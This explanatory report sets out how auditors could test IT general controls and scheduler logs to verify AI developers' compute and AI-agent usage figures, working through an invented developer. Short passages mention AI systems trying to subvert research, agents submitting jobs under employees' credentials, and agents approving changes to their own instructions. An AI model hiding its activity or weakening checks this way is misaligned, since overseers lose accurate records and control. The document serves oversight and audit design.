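# IT general controls and tamper-evident logs for verifying AI developers' compute and usage records

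## What would be attested, and which systems produce the figures?

IT general controls are a company's controls over who can get into its computer systems, how its programs change, and how the systems run from day to day. A tamper-evident log is a record built so that a checker can detect later alterations, though it may not prevent them. Auditors of company accounts routinely test IT general controls because almost every number in the accounts comes from a computer. The same methods may soon matter for AI developers, who may have to tell regulators how much computing power ("compute") they use, what they use it for, and how much of their research AI agents carry out. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model takes a series of actions by itself, such as writing code and launching experiments. Outsiders cannot observe any of these quantities directly, so the figures have to come from the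 developer's own machines, which its own staff run.

Some developers have begun to voluntarily publish their own figures of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported a figure of 26%, but this is a share of work rather than compute, so both figures may be right. Nobody could check the 26% figure without knowing what it means for Claude, Anthropic's model, to "lead" a piece of research.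 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments.

### Which figures a developer might report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI is automating AI research and what effects this has. Some require surveys or special experiments, but compute distribution, capital share and AI permission lists draw mostly on information that a developer already has, so an auditor could plausibly check them.

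Compute distribution is how a developer divides its compute among model training stages, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Inference means running a trained model, and internal inference includes the developer's own coding and research agents. If internal inference grows faster than the compute that serves customers, agents may be doing more of the research. Chan and colleagues expect that developers already track compute closely, for cost control and planning. Sorting it into categories is harder, because a person or a classifier program has to judge whether a given job was an experiment or an evaluation, and two companies may well sort the same job differently.

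Capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on compute:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

A developer that spends $60 million on research compute and $40 million on salaries and everything else has a capital share of 60%. A rising share could mean that machines are replacing researchers, but Chan and colleagues name price changes, larger training runs and waste as rival explanations. If the price of compute doubled and nothing else changed, the share would rise to 75% ($120 million of $160 million), though no agent would have done any more work. Calculating the share requires payroll and purchasing records, so an auditor would have to look well beyond the computing cluster.

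An AI permission list is a set of rules rather than a total. It sets out which actions AI systems may take, such as changing production code, starting a training run or deploying a model, and what human approval each action needs. Practice can differ from the list, because managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. Even if an auditor found the list in good order, they would need other records to learn what the systems did.

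Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting of compute distribution, capital share, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, possibly releasing only industry-wide aggregates. Their reasons are mainly commercial. They rate compute distribution as highly sensitive because competitors could learn from it how large a developer's resources are and how productively it uses them. They rate capital share as moderately sensitive. Their recommendation omits permission lists, even though they rate these as moderately to highly sensitive because a detailed list could expose security weaknesses. A high-level summary would reveal less. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They consider agents' permissions better suited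 to a public summary, and would send details of a company's defences against its own rogue employees to the regulator in a confidential annex.

When evidence is secret, readers must rely on whoever has seen it, and sometimes that person cannot share it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, the outside evaluator, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Aggregates do not solve the problem, because one developer's false figure becomes part of the industry total, where no reader can find it.

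Chan and colleagues concede that figures a company collects about itself may be hard to verify, and that a company afraid of government intervention could understate its automation. Outsiders can estimate some of these figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), for example, describes an effort to estimate how much compute the largest developers use. Such an estimate can show whether a total is of the right order of magnitude, but finding out who submitted a particular job requires examining the developer's own records.

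### What it means to attest a figure

In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner tests a statement against agreed criteria and gives a conclusion. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers such work outside ordinary financial audits and defines criteria as the benchmarks used to measure the subject matter. For a compute figure, the criteria would specify what counts as an accelerator (a specialised chip for training and running AI models), when an hour starts and stops, which clusters are in scope, and what makes a job an agent's job. The people who will use the conclusion must be able to see these criteria.

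Evidence is the information the practitioner uses to reach a conclusion, and it must be sufficient in both quantity and quality. The conclusion can provide either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion on the figure. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. A misstatement is a difference between the reported figure and the figure that correctly applying the criteria would produce. It can be deliberate or accidental, and it can be an omission.

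A practitioner may accept the work only if they expect to be able to obtain the necessary evidence. If the client imposes a restriction that the practitioner believes will prevent any conclusion, the practitioner must decline the work as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires otherwise. A developer can therefore have its compute figures attested without publishing them, but it must give the practitioner the records needed to reach a conclusion.

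Hardware attestation, a term from computer engineering, is a signed statement from a chip about the device and the software loaded on it. Unlike an auditor's attestation, it describes the state of one machine and is produced without human judgement. An auditor might accept such a statement as evidence about a cluster, but would still have to judge whether 38 million accelerator-hours is a fair total for a quarter.

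IT general controls matter because an auditor cannot watch every entry as the system writes it. ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, notes in its guidance on the auditing standard ISA 315 that one of these controls alone is typically not enough to address a specific risk of misstatement. For example, a rule that only two engineers may edit the usage database limits who could have introduced incorrect data, but it does not ensure that the database is correct.

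A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. An auditor who holds the hash of a file from April can recompute it in July to check whether the file has changed. This tests integrity, which means that recorded entries have not changed since they were written. Completeness means that everything that should have been recorded was recorded. ISA 315 defines "integrity" more broadly, to include completeness, accuracy and validity, which can mislead a reader who moves between auditors' and engineers' documents. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) separates integrity from completeness, since a log can pass every test for alteration and still lack an event that was never recorded.

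Zhao also adapts the preconditions of an assurance engagement to claims about agents. Before anyone reads a record, the parties must settle the policy and its version, the actions and period in scope, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A compute figure needs much the same details settled in advance.

### An invented quarter

A hypothetical developer has 20,000 accelerators, or AI chips. An accelerator-hour is one chip allocated for one hour, so the developer's capacity over a 92-day quarter is 20,000 × 24 × 92, or 44.16 million accelerator-hours. The developer reports that it used 38.0 million of them in 5 million jobs, where a job is one request to run a program on one or more chips. It also reports that 30% of the accelerator-hours it used, or 11.4 million, went to jobs that AI agents submitted.

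The reported figures imply that the developer used about 86% of its capacity and that the average job took 7.6 accelerator-hours. If the count of 20,000 chips is right, true usage cannot exceed 44.16 million accelerator-hours, so the developer can have understated its total by at most 6.16 million. The chip count does not limit the agents' share of that usage, which could in principle be anywhere from zero to 100%.

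The wording also needs care because agents' share of accelerator-hours can differ from their share of jobs. If agents submitted 4 million jobs averaging 2.85 accelerator-hours and employees submitted 1 million averaging 26.6, agents would account for 30% of the hours, as reported, but 80% of the jobs. The criteria also need to define "submitted by". An engineer may ask an agent for ten experiments and leave it to launch them, or may launch by hand a script that an agent wrote. A rule based only on the submitting account would assign the first case to the agent and the second to the engineer.

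Accelerator-hours also measure how long chips are allocated to a job, not how much arithmetic they do. An idle chip counts the same as a busy one, and an old chip the same as a new one. Chan and colleagues define compute distribution in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. To convert the invented developer's total into FLOP, an auditor would need to know which chips ran each job and how heavily they were used.

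### From the chips to the published number

The 38.0 million figure starts with the job scheduler, the program that queues requests and assigns chips to them. It keeps a scheduler record of each job's submitter, chips, and start and end times. A job that held 64 chips for two and a half hours accounts for 160 accelerator-hours. An automatic transfer copies these records into an accounting database, and at the end of the quarter an analyst runs a query that selects the relevant jobs and adds up their hours. The result is a system-generated report, which auditors call "information produced by the entity". Someone pastes it into a spreadsheet to make adjustments and calculate percentages. A manager approves the outcome, and the company sends it to the regulator.

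Business reports in general go through similar steps. *IT Audit Considerations for Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, lists problems that audits commonly find in this process: transfers load only part of the data, staff change queries without change controls or edit Excel exports without leaving a trace, and too many people can alter data or reports. These problems arise in financial auditing, where companies have long experience, and a capacity-planning database has probably had less scrutiny than a ledger.

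For the invented developer, each step leaves room for an honest error and for a deliberate falsification:

| Step | An error | A falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The inventory omits 1,000 rented accelerators, and with them 2.2 million accelerator-hours of capacity | The developer trains a model on a cluster that it never declares |
| Scheduler | After a crash, the scheduler counts the same hours of a restarted job twice | An employee has an agent submit its jobs under the employee's own account |
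| Accounting database | One day's transfer fails, and about 413,000 accelerator-hours go missing | An administrator deletes the entries of a secret project |
| Query | The analyst selects jobs by start date, and so loses the hours of jobs that began before the quarter and ran into it | The analyst adds a filter that leaves out one team |
| Spreadsheet | A sum stops short of the last rows | Someone types a lower total over the formula |
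| Published number | The company prints the 30% as a share of jobs | An executive sends the regulator a lower figure than the one staff calculated |

An inventory that begins with purchase records would miss the rented chips in the first row. This is a realistic risk because some developers mainly rent capacity from other companies. Epoch AI therefore distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

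Where a fault enters strongly affects how hard it is to find. A false total in the spreadsheet leaves the database untouched, so an auditor who reruns the query will get a different figure from the published one. An undeclared cluster may never appear in the scheduler, in which case the database, query, spreadsheet and published number will all agree. If agents borrow employees' accounts to submit jobs totaling 3.8 million accelerator-hours, the agents' reported share drops from 30% to 20% while the total stays at 38.0 million. An auditor who compares that total with the developer's capacity will find nothing wrong.

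## How do auditors test the controls over access, changes and operations?

An auditor can find out who was able to alter the scheduler records or the programs that process them, and whether the company controlled what those people did. This matters because the auditor cannot check 5 million records against the chips that ran the jobs, which have long since been used for other jobs.

### What the controls cover

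Auditors commonly sort IT general controls into four areas. Access controls limit who can log in to a system and what they can do there. Program change controls govern how staff alter software already in use. Computer operations covers the daily running of systems, including scheduled transfers, backups and handling failures. Program development covers building or buying new systems and moving old data into them.

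IT Governance Institute's *IT Control Objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley* (2004) offers sample tests for all four areas. It was a guide for companies preparing for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that made managers assess their own financial controls every year. ISA 315, the international standard on identifying risks of misstatement, treats development as a kind of change and so has only three areas. Australia's standard-setter, the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, publishes its own text of that standard. An appendix to AUASB's *ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* pairs typical risks with controls that address them. The last column here applies those pairs to the invented developer:

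| Area | Risk | Typical control | Possible effect on the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | People can do more than their duties require | Managers approve access, review it and remove it when people leave | A former engineer can still cancel or relabel jobs |
| Access | Someone edits data without going through the application | Only authorised staff can reach the database tables | An administrator deletes a project's entries with one command |
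| Program change | Someone makes an improper change to a program or to a report's logic | Staff test and approve changes before release, and programmers cannot release their own | A new version of the transfer program drops restarted jobs |
| Operations | Scheduled programs run wrongly, partly or without authorisation | Few people can edit the schedule, and staff follow up failed runs | A nightly transfer fails and nobody notices |
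| Operations | The company cannot recover lost data | Staff make regular backups | A disk failure destroys a week of scheduler records |
| Development | Moving data to a new system loses or duplicates some of it | Managers approve a reconciliation of the old data with the new | Half of July disappears when the accounting database moves |

In the standard, "job scheduling" refers to batch programs that run on a timetable, such as the nightly transfer. An AI developer's job scheduler is also the application that creates the records, so the auditor has to examine it in both roles.

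Controls have to hold at four layers, because someone with access to a lower layer can often bypass the controls above it. The application is the program people use, here the scheduler or the accounting software. The database stores the records, the operating system runs the machines, and the network connects them. Even if the scheduler gives nobody a way to delete a finished job, a database administrator may be able to delete the job's row directly. Someone with administrative rights over the operating system may be able to take over a colleague's credentials, add a new user or run a script, all of which AUASB lists as ways to override other controls. An auditor who checked only the scheduler's permissions would miss both risks. At the network layer, the main concerns are remote access and whether the company separates internet-facing systems from those that hold the records.

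How much an auditor tests depends on the software. For a simple commercial package, AUASB suggests that the auditor need only confirm that the company has no source code installed, because staff cannot rewrite the program without it. That check is not enough for an AI developer whose engineers maintain their own version of a scheduler.

### From a walkthrough to evidence for the whole quarter

Auditors often test general controls early because other controls depend on them. For example, a scheduler check that rejects any job without a project code is useful only while engineers cannot quietly switch it off. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026) calls this "control dependency". An auditor who expects the general controls to fail may skip testing the controls that depend on them and report the weakness. The manual, which includes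 GAO's *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire* (2026) as an appendix, is for government audits, but its methods do not assume any particular technology.

Auditors usually start with a walkthrough. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a listed company's controls over financial reporting, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's records, using the same documents and systems as the staff. At the invented developer, the auditor might pick the job that held 64 chips for two and a half hours. They would ask the engineer to show how it was submitted, find its scheduler record and the matching entry in the accounting database, and confirm that it contributed 160 accelerator-hours. At each step they would also ask what happens when things go wrong, including how the transfer handles a job that crashed and restarted, who can correct an entry, and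 when somebody last did so. By asking these questions, the auditor learns about kinds of job that the chosen example does not represent.

Auditors next judge the design of the controls, meaning whether they would work if competent people with the proper authority carried them out as prescribed. For example, a review of administrators each January cannot catch someone who gained administrator rights in July and lost them in September, however carefully the manager does it. GAO adds a separate check that the company has put the control into use, since a written procedure shows only what someone intended.

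The auditor then needs evidence that the control worked throughout the period. The PCAOB allows an opinion on whether controls are effective at year-end to rest on less than a full year of operation, but an auditor who relies on controls when checking the figures themselves needs evidence for the entire period of reliance. A compute total resembles the second case because it builds up over the whole quarter, such as the 92 days from July to September. If the developer only began restricting database access on 1 September, the restriction did not protect the July and August records. If a new control replaces an old one partway through the quarter, the auditor may have to test both. Tests done in August need some follow-up to cover the remaining weeks.

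The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly before they call it effective. They cannot infer that the controls worked from recomputing a total and finding it correct. An unlocked database may contain no false entries only because nobody has yet had a reason to write one.

### Inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance

These are the four basic ways to test a control, and PCAOB ranks them in that order, from the least evidence to the most. Take a monthly review in which a manager at the invented developer checks the list of cluster administrators:

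- **Inquiry:** the auditor asks the manager how the review works and what they do about a name they do not recognise.
- **Observation:** the auditor watches the manager carry out September's review.
- **Inspection:** the auditor reads the signed lists from July, August and September, along with the requests to remove access that followed.
- **Reperformance:** the auditor obtains the same lists, does the review again independently and compares the results.

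Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Observation gives good evidence for the day on which the auditor is present, but as GAO notes, none for any other day, and people who know that an auditor is watching may take more care than usual. Inspection reaches back over the whole quarter, although a signature does not show that the manager read the list. Reperformance can reveal this. If the auditor finds four former employees on a list that the manager approved without comment, the review took place but did not work. (GAO classes reperformance as a form of inspection, which makes little practical difference.)

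The number of instances to test depends on how often the control operates. For small populations, GAO's manual suggests testing two to four of a monthly control's 12 instances in a year, and five to nine of a weekly control's 52. A monthly review happens only three times in a quarter, so the auditor may as well examine all three. For controls that operate daily or more often, the manual calls for statistical sampling.

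Auditors who test a random sample are likely to detect a frequent failure but unlikely to detect a single deliberate violation. Suppose the hypothetical developer releases 3,000 software changes in the quarter and the auditor picks 60 at random. If 5% of all changes lacked approval, the chance that the sample would include none of them is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. But if an employee made just one unapproved change to hide a project's jobs, the chance of picking it is 60 in 3,000, or 2%. Auditors can avoid this problem when records are machine-readable, as those from clusters and code repositories routinely are, because GAO allows them to use software that tests every item. A program can compare all 3,000 changes with their approvals about as easily as 60, though a person still has to judge whether an approval was sensible.

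### Tests of access on a cluster

The auditor first checks a list of everyone with administrator rights over the scheduler, the database and the machines they run on against the personnel department's list of current staff. The auditor asks for an explanation of any administrator missing from the staff list, who may be a contractor, since personnel lists often omit them. For the others, the auditor asks whether their present job requires the access. A person who ran the cluster two years ago and now works in marketing, for example, probably should not be able to delete scheduler records.

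To check how quickly leavers lost access, the auditor compares the date each person left with the date their account closed. Suppose 50 people left during the quarter. Of their accounts, 46 closed the same day and four stayed open for three to 25 days. The auditor then checks whether anyone logged in to those four accounts after their owners left, and what the accounts could do. The PCAOB does not require a control to work without any deviation. A leftover account that could only view a dashboard is a minor issue, but one that could edit the accounting database needs much closer attention.

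These comparisons are reliable only if the lists are complete. An administrator who wanted to hide an account could leave it out of the export, so the auditor should watch someone run the export or check its settings. The list also has to cover the right dates. A list of accounts open on 30 September will omit an account created on 10 August and deleted on 12 August, which the auditor can find only by checking the record of account creations and deletions.

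Many accounts do not belong to any one person. GAO lists shared, service, temporary and emergency accounts, among others. Emergency accounts need particular attention because they may bypass the normal approval process, so that an engineer can repair a broken cluster at night without waiting for a manager. The auditor checks who may use them and under what conditions. For each use during the quarter, the auditor then looks for the incident that justified it, the approval, a log of what the person did, and a record of when the access ended. If someone used emergency access to the accounting database on the last night of the quarter and no incident report exists, the auditor would ask for an explanation.

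### Tests of changes and separation of duties

To test changes, auditors should take the list of versions that went into live use and trace each one back to a request, test results and an approval that came before the release. If they started from approved requests instead, they would miss any change that nobody requested. The IT Governance Institute sets a separate test for emergency changes, which staff may approve afterwards. The auditor checks that the approval did follow, that someone independent reviewed the work, and that any special access ended. A company that labels a third of its changes "emergency" can release that third without prior approval.

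Separation of duties means dividing work so that no single person controls every critical stage. GAO holds that programmers should not be able to move code into live use or have access to live data. To test this, the auditor lists everyone who can write code for the accounting pipeline and everyone who can release it, and looks for names on both lists. The auditor can also ask an engineer to try to release their own unapproved change, and watch the result. If the system blocks the change, that is better evidence than a policy document that forbids such releases.

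Software companies often deliberately break the traditional rule of separating duties, because they release many times a day and want engineers to see their own work through to production. KPMG's *IT controls and ICFR* (2024) links this greater autonomy to a rise in change control failures. A company can give engineers this autonomy and still separate duties if its release system requires a second person's approval and the engineer cannot turn that requirement off. Where a company cannot separate duties at all, GAO accepts alternatives such as a supervisor's review or later monitoring of the logs, and the auditor then tests the alternative.

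GAO also says that administrators of systems, databases and networks should not maintain the company's logging tools or review the reports from them. This separation matters especially for compute records, because otherwise an administrator who deletes a project's scheduler records could also delete the evidence of the deletion.

### Tests of operations and new systems

The nightly transfer from the scheduler to the accounting database should run 92 times in the quarter. The auditor obtains the log of all 92 runs and, for each failure, looks for an alert, a rerun and a comparison of the number of records sent with the number received. One uncorrected failure would understate the quarter's total by about 1%. A partial failure is more dangerous because the program may report success after loading only some of the records. Comparing the counts will catch this only if the company does it every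 night, not just after an error message.

The IT Governance Institute advises auditors to check that backups exist for a sample of files and that the company has tested restoring them. An untested backup may turn out to be unreadable. Restoring an old backup can also introduce errors. If engineers restore the accounting database on Thursday from Tuesday's backup, Wednesday's jobs will be missing until somebody reloads them.

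Program development controls matter in any quarter when the company replaces a relevant system. The auditor compares the totals before and after the move to the new system and checks that a manager approved the result. If the old and new schedulers ran at the same time, the auditor also looks for jobs that both recorded.

Companies with long experience of such audits still fail them. KPMG cites a review of US companies' disclosures from 2004 to 2022 by the research firm Ideagen Audit Analytics. In that review, IT problems became for the first time the issue that auditors cited most often when they judged a company's financial controls ineffective. Recurring themes included weak control over administrators and failure to identify every system that fed the accounts. Companies reporting for the first time made up an unusually large share of the bad results in 2021 and 2022. KPMG sells help with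 these problems, but the underlying counts come from the companies' own filings. An AI developer that had to report its compute for the first time would be in much the same position as these first-time reporters, with systems that weren't built for an audit.

### Why one test can be enough for an automated control

Unlike a person, a conventional program does the same thing each time until somebody changes it. An auditor could submit a test job that holds eight chips for half an hour and check that the accounting software records four accelerator-hours. If it does, and the change and access controls worked all quarter, repeating the same test would add little. The auditor would do better to try a few different cases, such as a job that restarts or one that runs past midnight on the last day of the quarter.

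The PCAOB lets auditors extend this reasoning from one year to the next, a practice it calls "benchmarking". The auditor tests an automated control once to set a baseline. In later years, they may skip the specific test if they verify that the control has not changed and continue to find the general controls over program changes, access and operations effective. Benchmarking depends on these general controls because, if any engineer can replace the program without leaving a trace, a successful test in July is no evidence that the control works in August.

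The program's results can also change while its code stays the same. PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest from a table of rates, which will produce wrong results if someone alters the table. The invented developer's software would need a similar table to tell agents' accounts from employees' accounts. Reclassifying one busy account would shift its accelerator-hours between agents and employees without any change to the code, so the table needs the same protection as the program. A baseline can also become outdated. For example, a program written for jobs that keep the same number of chips from start to finish may begin to miscount when engineers allow jobs to grow and shrink as they run. Benchmarking will therefore save little work for a company that rewrites its cluster software every few weeks.

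### Controls that a cloud provider runs

If the developer rents some of its accelerators, the provider decides who can enter the data centre and who administers the physical machines. The provider may not want every customer's auditor to come and check these controls, so it can instead hire an independent auditor and give customers the resulting service-organisation report. A type 1 report covers only the design of the provider's controls at one date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, and includes the auditor's tests and their results.

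The developer's auditor still has to make several checks on the report, and PCAOB sets out most of them. The report has to cover the right period. If it ends on 30 June, it contains no tests from the quarter that begins on 1 July, so an auditor examining that quarter asks what has changed since and may need further evidence. The report also has to cover the right controls. Many such reports deal with matters that affect customers' financial accounts, and a report showing that the provider bills correctly may not address whether the provider records every hour for which a chip was allocated. The auditor should also look into the reputation, competence and independence of whoever wrote the report.

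Finally, the conclusions in these reports often depend on the customer having certain controls of its own. A provider may have good controls over its own staff but leave each customer to decide who holds the administrator password for the rented cluster. If 40 engineers at the developer share that password, the provider's clean report does not show that access to the cluster is well controlled. Where the report doesn't provide enough evidence, the auditor can visit the provider to test the controls there, or ask another auditor to do it.

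### When AI agents hold accounts, write code and approve changes

BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* says that the four control areas still apply when some of the users are AI agents, and that the controls may have to extend to new components, including the model itself and the software that coordinates agents. An agent might be built into an application, operate the application's screens as a person would, or connect directly through a programming interface. A review of user accounts could easily miss an agent that connects directly.

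Comparing the administrator list with the staff list works badly for AI agents because they have no personnel records to show when their access should end. The company needs an equivalent, such as a register that lists each agent account's responsible employee, purpose, permissions and expiry date. The auditor could then look for accounts that are still active after their task has ended or their responsible employee has left. Agents may also create hundreds of short-lived accounts, almost all of which a quarterly review would miss.

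According to AUASB, authentication is meant to ensure that each user logs in with their own credentials. If an engineer gives an agent their password or access key, the logs attribute everything the agent does to the engineer, and the agents' reported share of compute comes out too low. The auditor can look for signs of this, such as an engineer's account that submits jobs every four minutes for 60 hours. A better control would require agents to use separate credentials that the scheduler can recognise. The auditor could then test whether an agent can submit a job without them.

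When agents write code and people approve it, the approval step remains, but the human review may become cursory. An engineer who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The auditor can calculate the time per change from the timestamps and ask whether anybody could have read the changes that quickly. BDO draws on a distinction made by COSO, a US committee that publishes a widely used framework for internal control. COSO uses the term "reliance" when managers depend on an AI system's output to carry out a control without adequately redoing or checking the work. An engineer who approves a change after reading only an AI-written summary is relying on the AI system in this sense, while one who reads the code and runs the tests is not. IT general controls matter in both cases, but much more under reliance, because the AI system is then doing the checking.

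If a second agent approves the change and no person is involved, using two accounts may not be enough to separate the duties. Dividing duties helps because one party is likely to notice what the other got wrong or tried to hide, but two copies of the same model may well miss the same problems. An employee who can edit both agents' instructions also controls both stages, which separation of duties should prevent. The auditor therefore has to check which models the two accounts use, who writes the agents' instructions and who can change them.

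It is also unclear whether an approving agent should be tested as a manual or an automated control. PCAOB asks whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence, which is hard to judge for an agent. One test can be enough for an automated control, but probably not for an agent, because an AI model may give different answers to similar requests and can be swapped for a newer version without any change to the surrounding program. An agent's approvals therefore probably need repeated testing, as human approvals do. An auditor could, for instance, mix some deliberately faulty changes into a set of past ones, run the set several times through the model version used during the quarter, and count how many faulty changes it approved. The company should also treat a new model or a new set of instructions as a program change, with its own request, tests and approval.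 If an agent may approve changes to its own instructions, it can both write and release code, even if no employee can do both.

### Do the standard controls neglect the logs?

In *Are IT General Controls Outdated?*, published by the IT auditors' association ISACA, Albeda (2022) argues that IT general controls have barely changed in more than a decade while computing has moved to the cloud. Albeda compared the list of controls in ISA 315 with two frameworks that cloud providers commonly use, and found that the standard leaves out many data protections, including encryption and key management, security monitoring, penetration testing, control over who can see audit logs, and safeguards for the logs' integrity.

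The list was never meant to be complete. ISA 315 offers examples that an auditor may consider, and the PCAOB tells auditors to put most of their effort where the risk of a material misstatement is highest. Albeda accepts that auditors can define further controls after assessing the risks. Albeda also concedes that confidentiality may matter less than integrity for financial reporting, and that the risk of an outsider altering data would seem low with strong authentication and tight limits on direct access. It may therefore be reasonable to leave out data-loss prevention when auditing a compute total, because stealing a copy of the scheduler records does not make them inaccurate.

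The 38.0 million accelerator-hours come from scheduler logs. In a financial audit, the auditor can often compare the company's records with a bank statement or a supplier's invoice, but there may be no outside document to compare these logs with. An auditor who planned around risk would put the protection of the logs near the top of the plan, but one who used the standard's examples as a checklist might not test it at all. GAO's guidance does have auditors examine whether the company protects audit records and logging tools from unauthorised changes and deletion, and whether the people who administer access can also alter the records of that access. On most clusters, at least a few administrators will be able to alter those records, and a test of access can show only how many of them there are and whether the company watches them.

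## How is a compute figure traced from the job scheduler to the report?

The 38.0 million accelerator-hours are a sum over 5 million scheduler records. To check the sum, an auditor must know what each record contains, who could have changed it, and how the developer turned the records into a total. In this example, the invented developer runs its clusters with Slurm, a widely used free job scheduler. SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, publishes a manual for each part.

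### What a scheduler record contains

Slurm's controller, the program that assigns chips to jobs, sends the details of each job to a second program, which writes them to a database. Staff read them with a command called sacct. SchedMD's *sacct* lists more than 100 fields, but only a few matter for a compute total. This is how they might look for the job that held 64 chips for two and a half hours:

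| Field | Entry | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Job ID | 4417302 | A job that restarts keeps its ID, so one ID can cover several runs |
| User | An engineer's login | This is whoever's credentials submitted the job |
| Account | speech-research | In Slurm, an "account" is a team or project, not a login |
| Allocated resources | 64 GPUs on 8 machines | The GPU count may be missing |
| Start | 12 August, 09:10 | Time spent waiting in the queue comes before this and does not count |
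| End | 12 August, 11:40 | A job that is still running has no end time |
| Final state | Completed | Failed and cancelled jobs may have used chips too |
| Restarts | 0 | A higher number means that earlier runs exist |

The chip count and the start and end times are enough to recompute the job's 160 accelerator-hours. These fields don't distinguish agents from people, so the developer has to add a label that does.

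Slurm's accounting does not track GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator, by default, according to SchedMD's *sacctmgr*. Unless someone has changed that setting, the database may list every job but lack the data needed to calculate accelerator-hours. Another setting stops Slurm from storing any job records. Some sites use it because they want to limit what users can run but do not need to track how much they use. The auditor should therefore check the settings for the whole quarter before examining any jobs.

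Instead of Slurm, many companies run AI jobs on Kubernetes, which starts programs in isolated containers across many machines. Its audit log records requests to the system, including who made each one and when, but not chip use. To calculate accelerator-hours from the log, the auditor would have to match the request that created each container with later updates showing when the container ran. The log is off until an administrator writes a policy for it, and a policy that keeps only basic details will omit the number of chips. The submitter can also be hard to identify. When an engineer submits a batch of work, an internal Kubernetes program usually creates the containers, so those requests carry the program's name and the auditor has to trace them back to the engineer's original request. A developer that uses Kubernetes probably needs a separate usage database, which the auditor would test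 much as they would test Slurm's.

### Who can change or delete a record

People can alter some parts of a Slurm record after the job has ended. Job owners can edit their own comments and a few other descriptive fields, which does not affect the total unless the developer uses one of those fields to classify jobs. Slurm's management command also has an option to overwrite the resources that a finished job held, and SchedMD's manual warns that this permanently destroys the original value. Changing 64 chips to 6 would cut the example job from 160 accelerator-hours to 15. However, the manual later omits resources from its list of fields that can be modified after a job ends. The auditor can check whether the overwrite works by asking an administrator to try it on a test job.

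SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* describes two levels of privileged user. Operators can add, change and remove users, accounts and other entries in the accounting database, and can appoint more operators. Admins have the same powers there and can also alter anything on the controller. The auditor should read Slurm's list of administrative changes, which includes the time of each change and the person responsible.

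Anyone who edits the database directly will not appear in that list. Slurm logs in to the database with a user name that has full privileges on the accounting tables, and the password is in a configuration file. Anyone who can read that file and reach the database can change any record. The access tests should therefore cover the file as well as the people with official administrator rights.

Records can also be lost through routine deletion. According to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, Slurm purges old records only if staff configure it to, and keeps an archive copy only if they have also turned on archiving. The manual's sample configuration deletes job records after 12 months and records of machine outages after one month. If the invented developer copied those settings, an auditor arriving in mid-November would find the jobs from July to September but not the outages. The sample does archive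 outages, but it does not set a location, and the default is a folder for temporary files, which many computers empty automatically. The auditor should agree on retention settings with the developer before the quarter starts.

### Testing the system-generated report

PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, requires auditors who use information produced by the company to test either its accuracy and completeness or the controls over them, including IT general controls where they apply. They must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for its purpose. The standard was written for financial audits, but the rule suits a compute figure well. A few administrators can probably get around the controls, so a careful auditor would test the data as well as the controls.

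Auditors of ordinary company accounts sometimes do too little to test the accuracy and completeness of company-produced information or other data and reports. *PCAOB staff offers observations, recommendations for auditors' evaluation of audit evidence* (Atwood, 2024) describes a staff report on inspection results. In both the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, 17% of the comment forms that staff issued involved this failure. This is a share of comment forms, not of all audits, so it does not show how common the failure is overall.

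The auditor starts with the source data, finding out which database the analyst used, which clusters send records to it, and whether the data passed through any other system on the way. If some of the chips are rented, the developer may hand over a usage file that it received from the cloud provider. The PCAOB has added a rule for such files, which applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). Under this rule, the auditor must understand where the file came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company modified it or the controls over its handling.

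Next comes the extraction logic. It helps to write the query in plain words before looking at any code. For the invented developer it might read:

The compute figure is the total number of accelerator-hours for all jobs on the clusters in scope from the start of 1 July to the end of 30 September. Every run of every job counts once, including runs that failed. A run's accelerator-hours are the number of accelerators it held multiplied by the hours it held them within those dates.

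The auditor compares this line by line with the code the analyst ran, and checks whether anyone changed the code during the quarter. As with the accounting software, the auditor can also run the code on a few invented jobs, including tricky ones, for which they already know the right answer.

Even a correctly written query can return the wrong records if the analyst runs it with the wrong parameters. By default, sacct covers only the cluster on which the analyst runs it, only the time since midnight, and only the latest run of each job. An ordinary user may see only their own jobs. The report would look normal if it omitted a small second cluster, whereas the wrong dates would make its total obviously too small. Settings stored in the analyst's login can also change what the command returns. The auditor should therefore obtain the exact command and rerun it from a different login.

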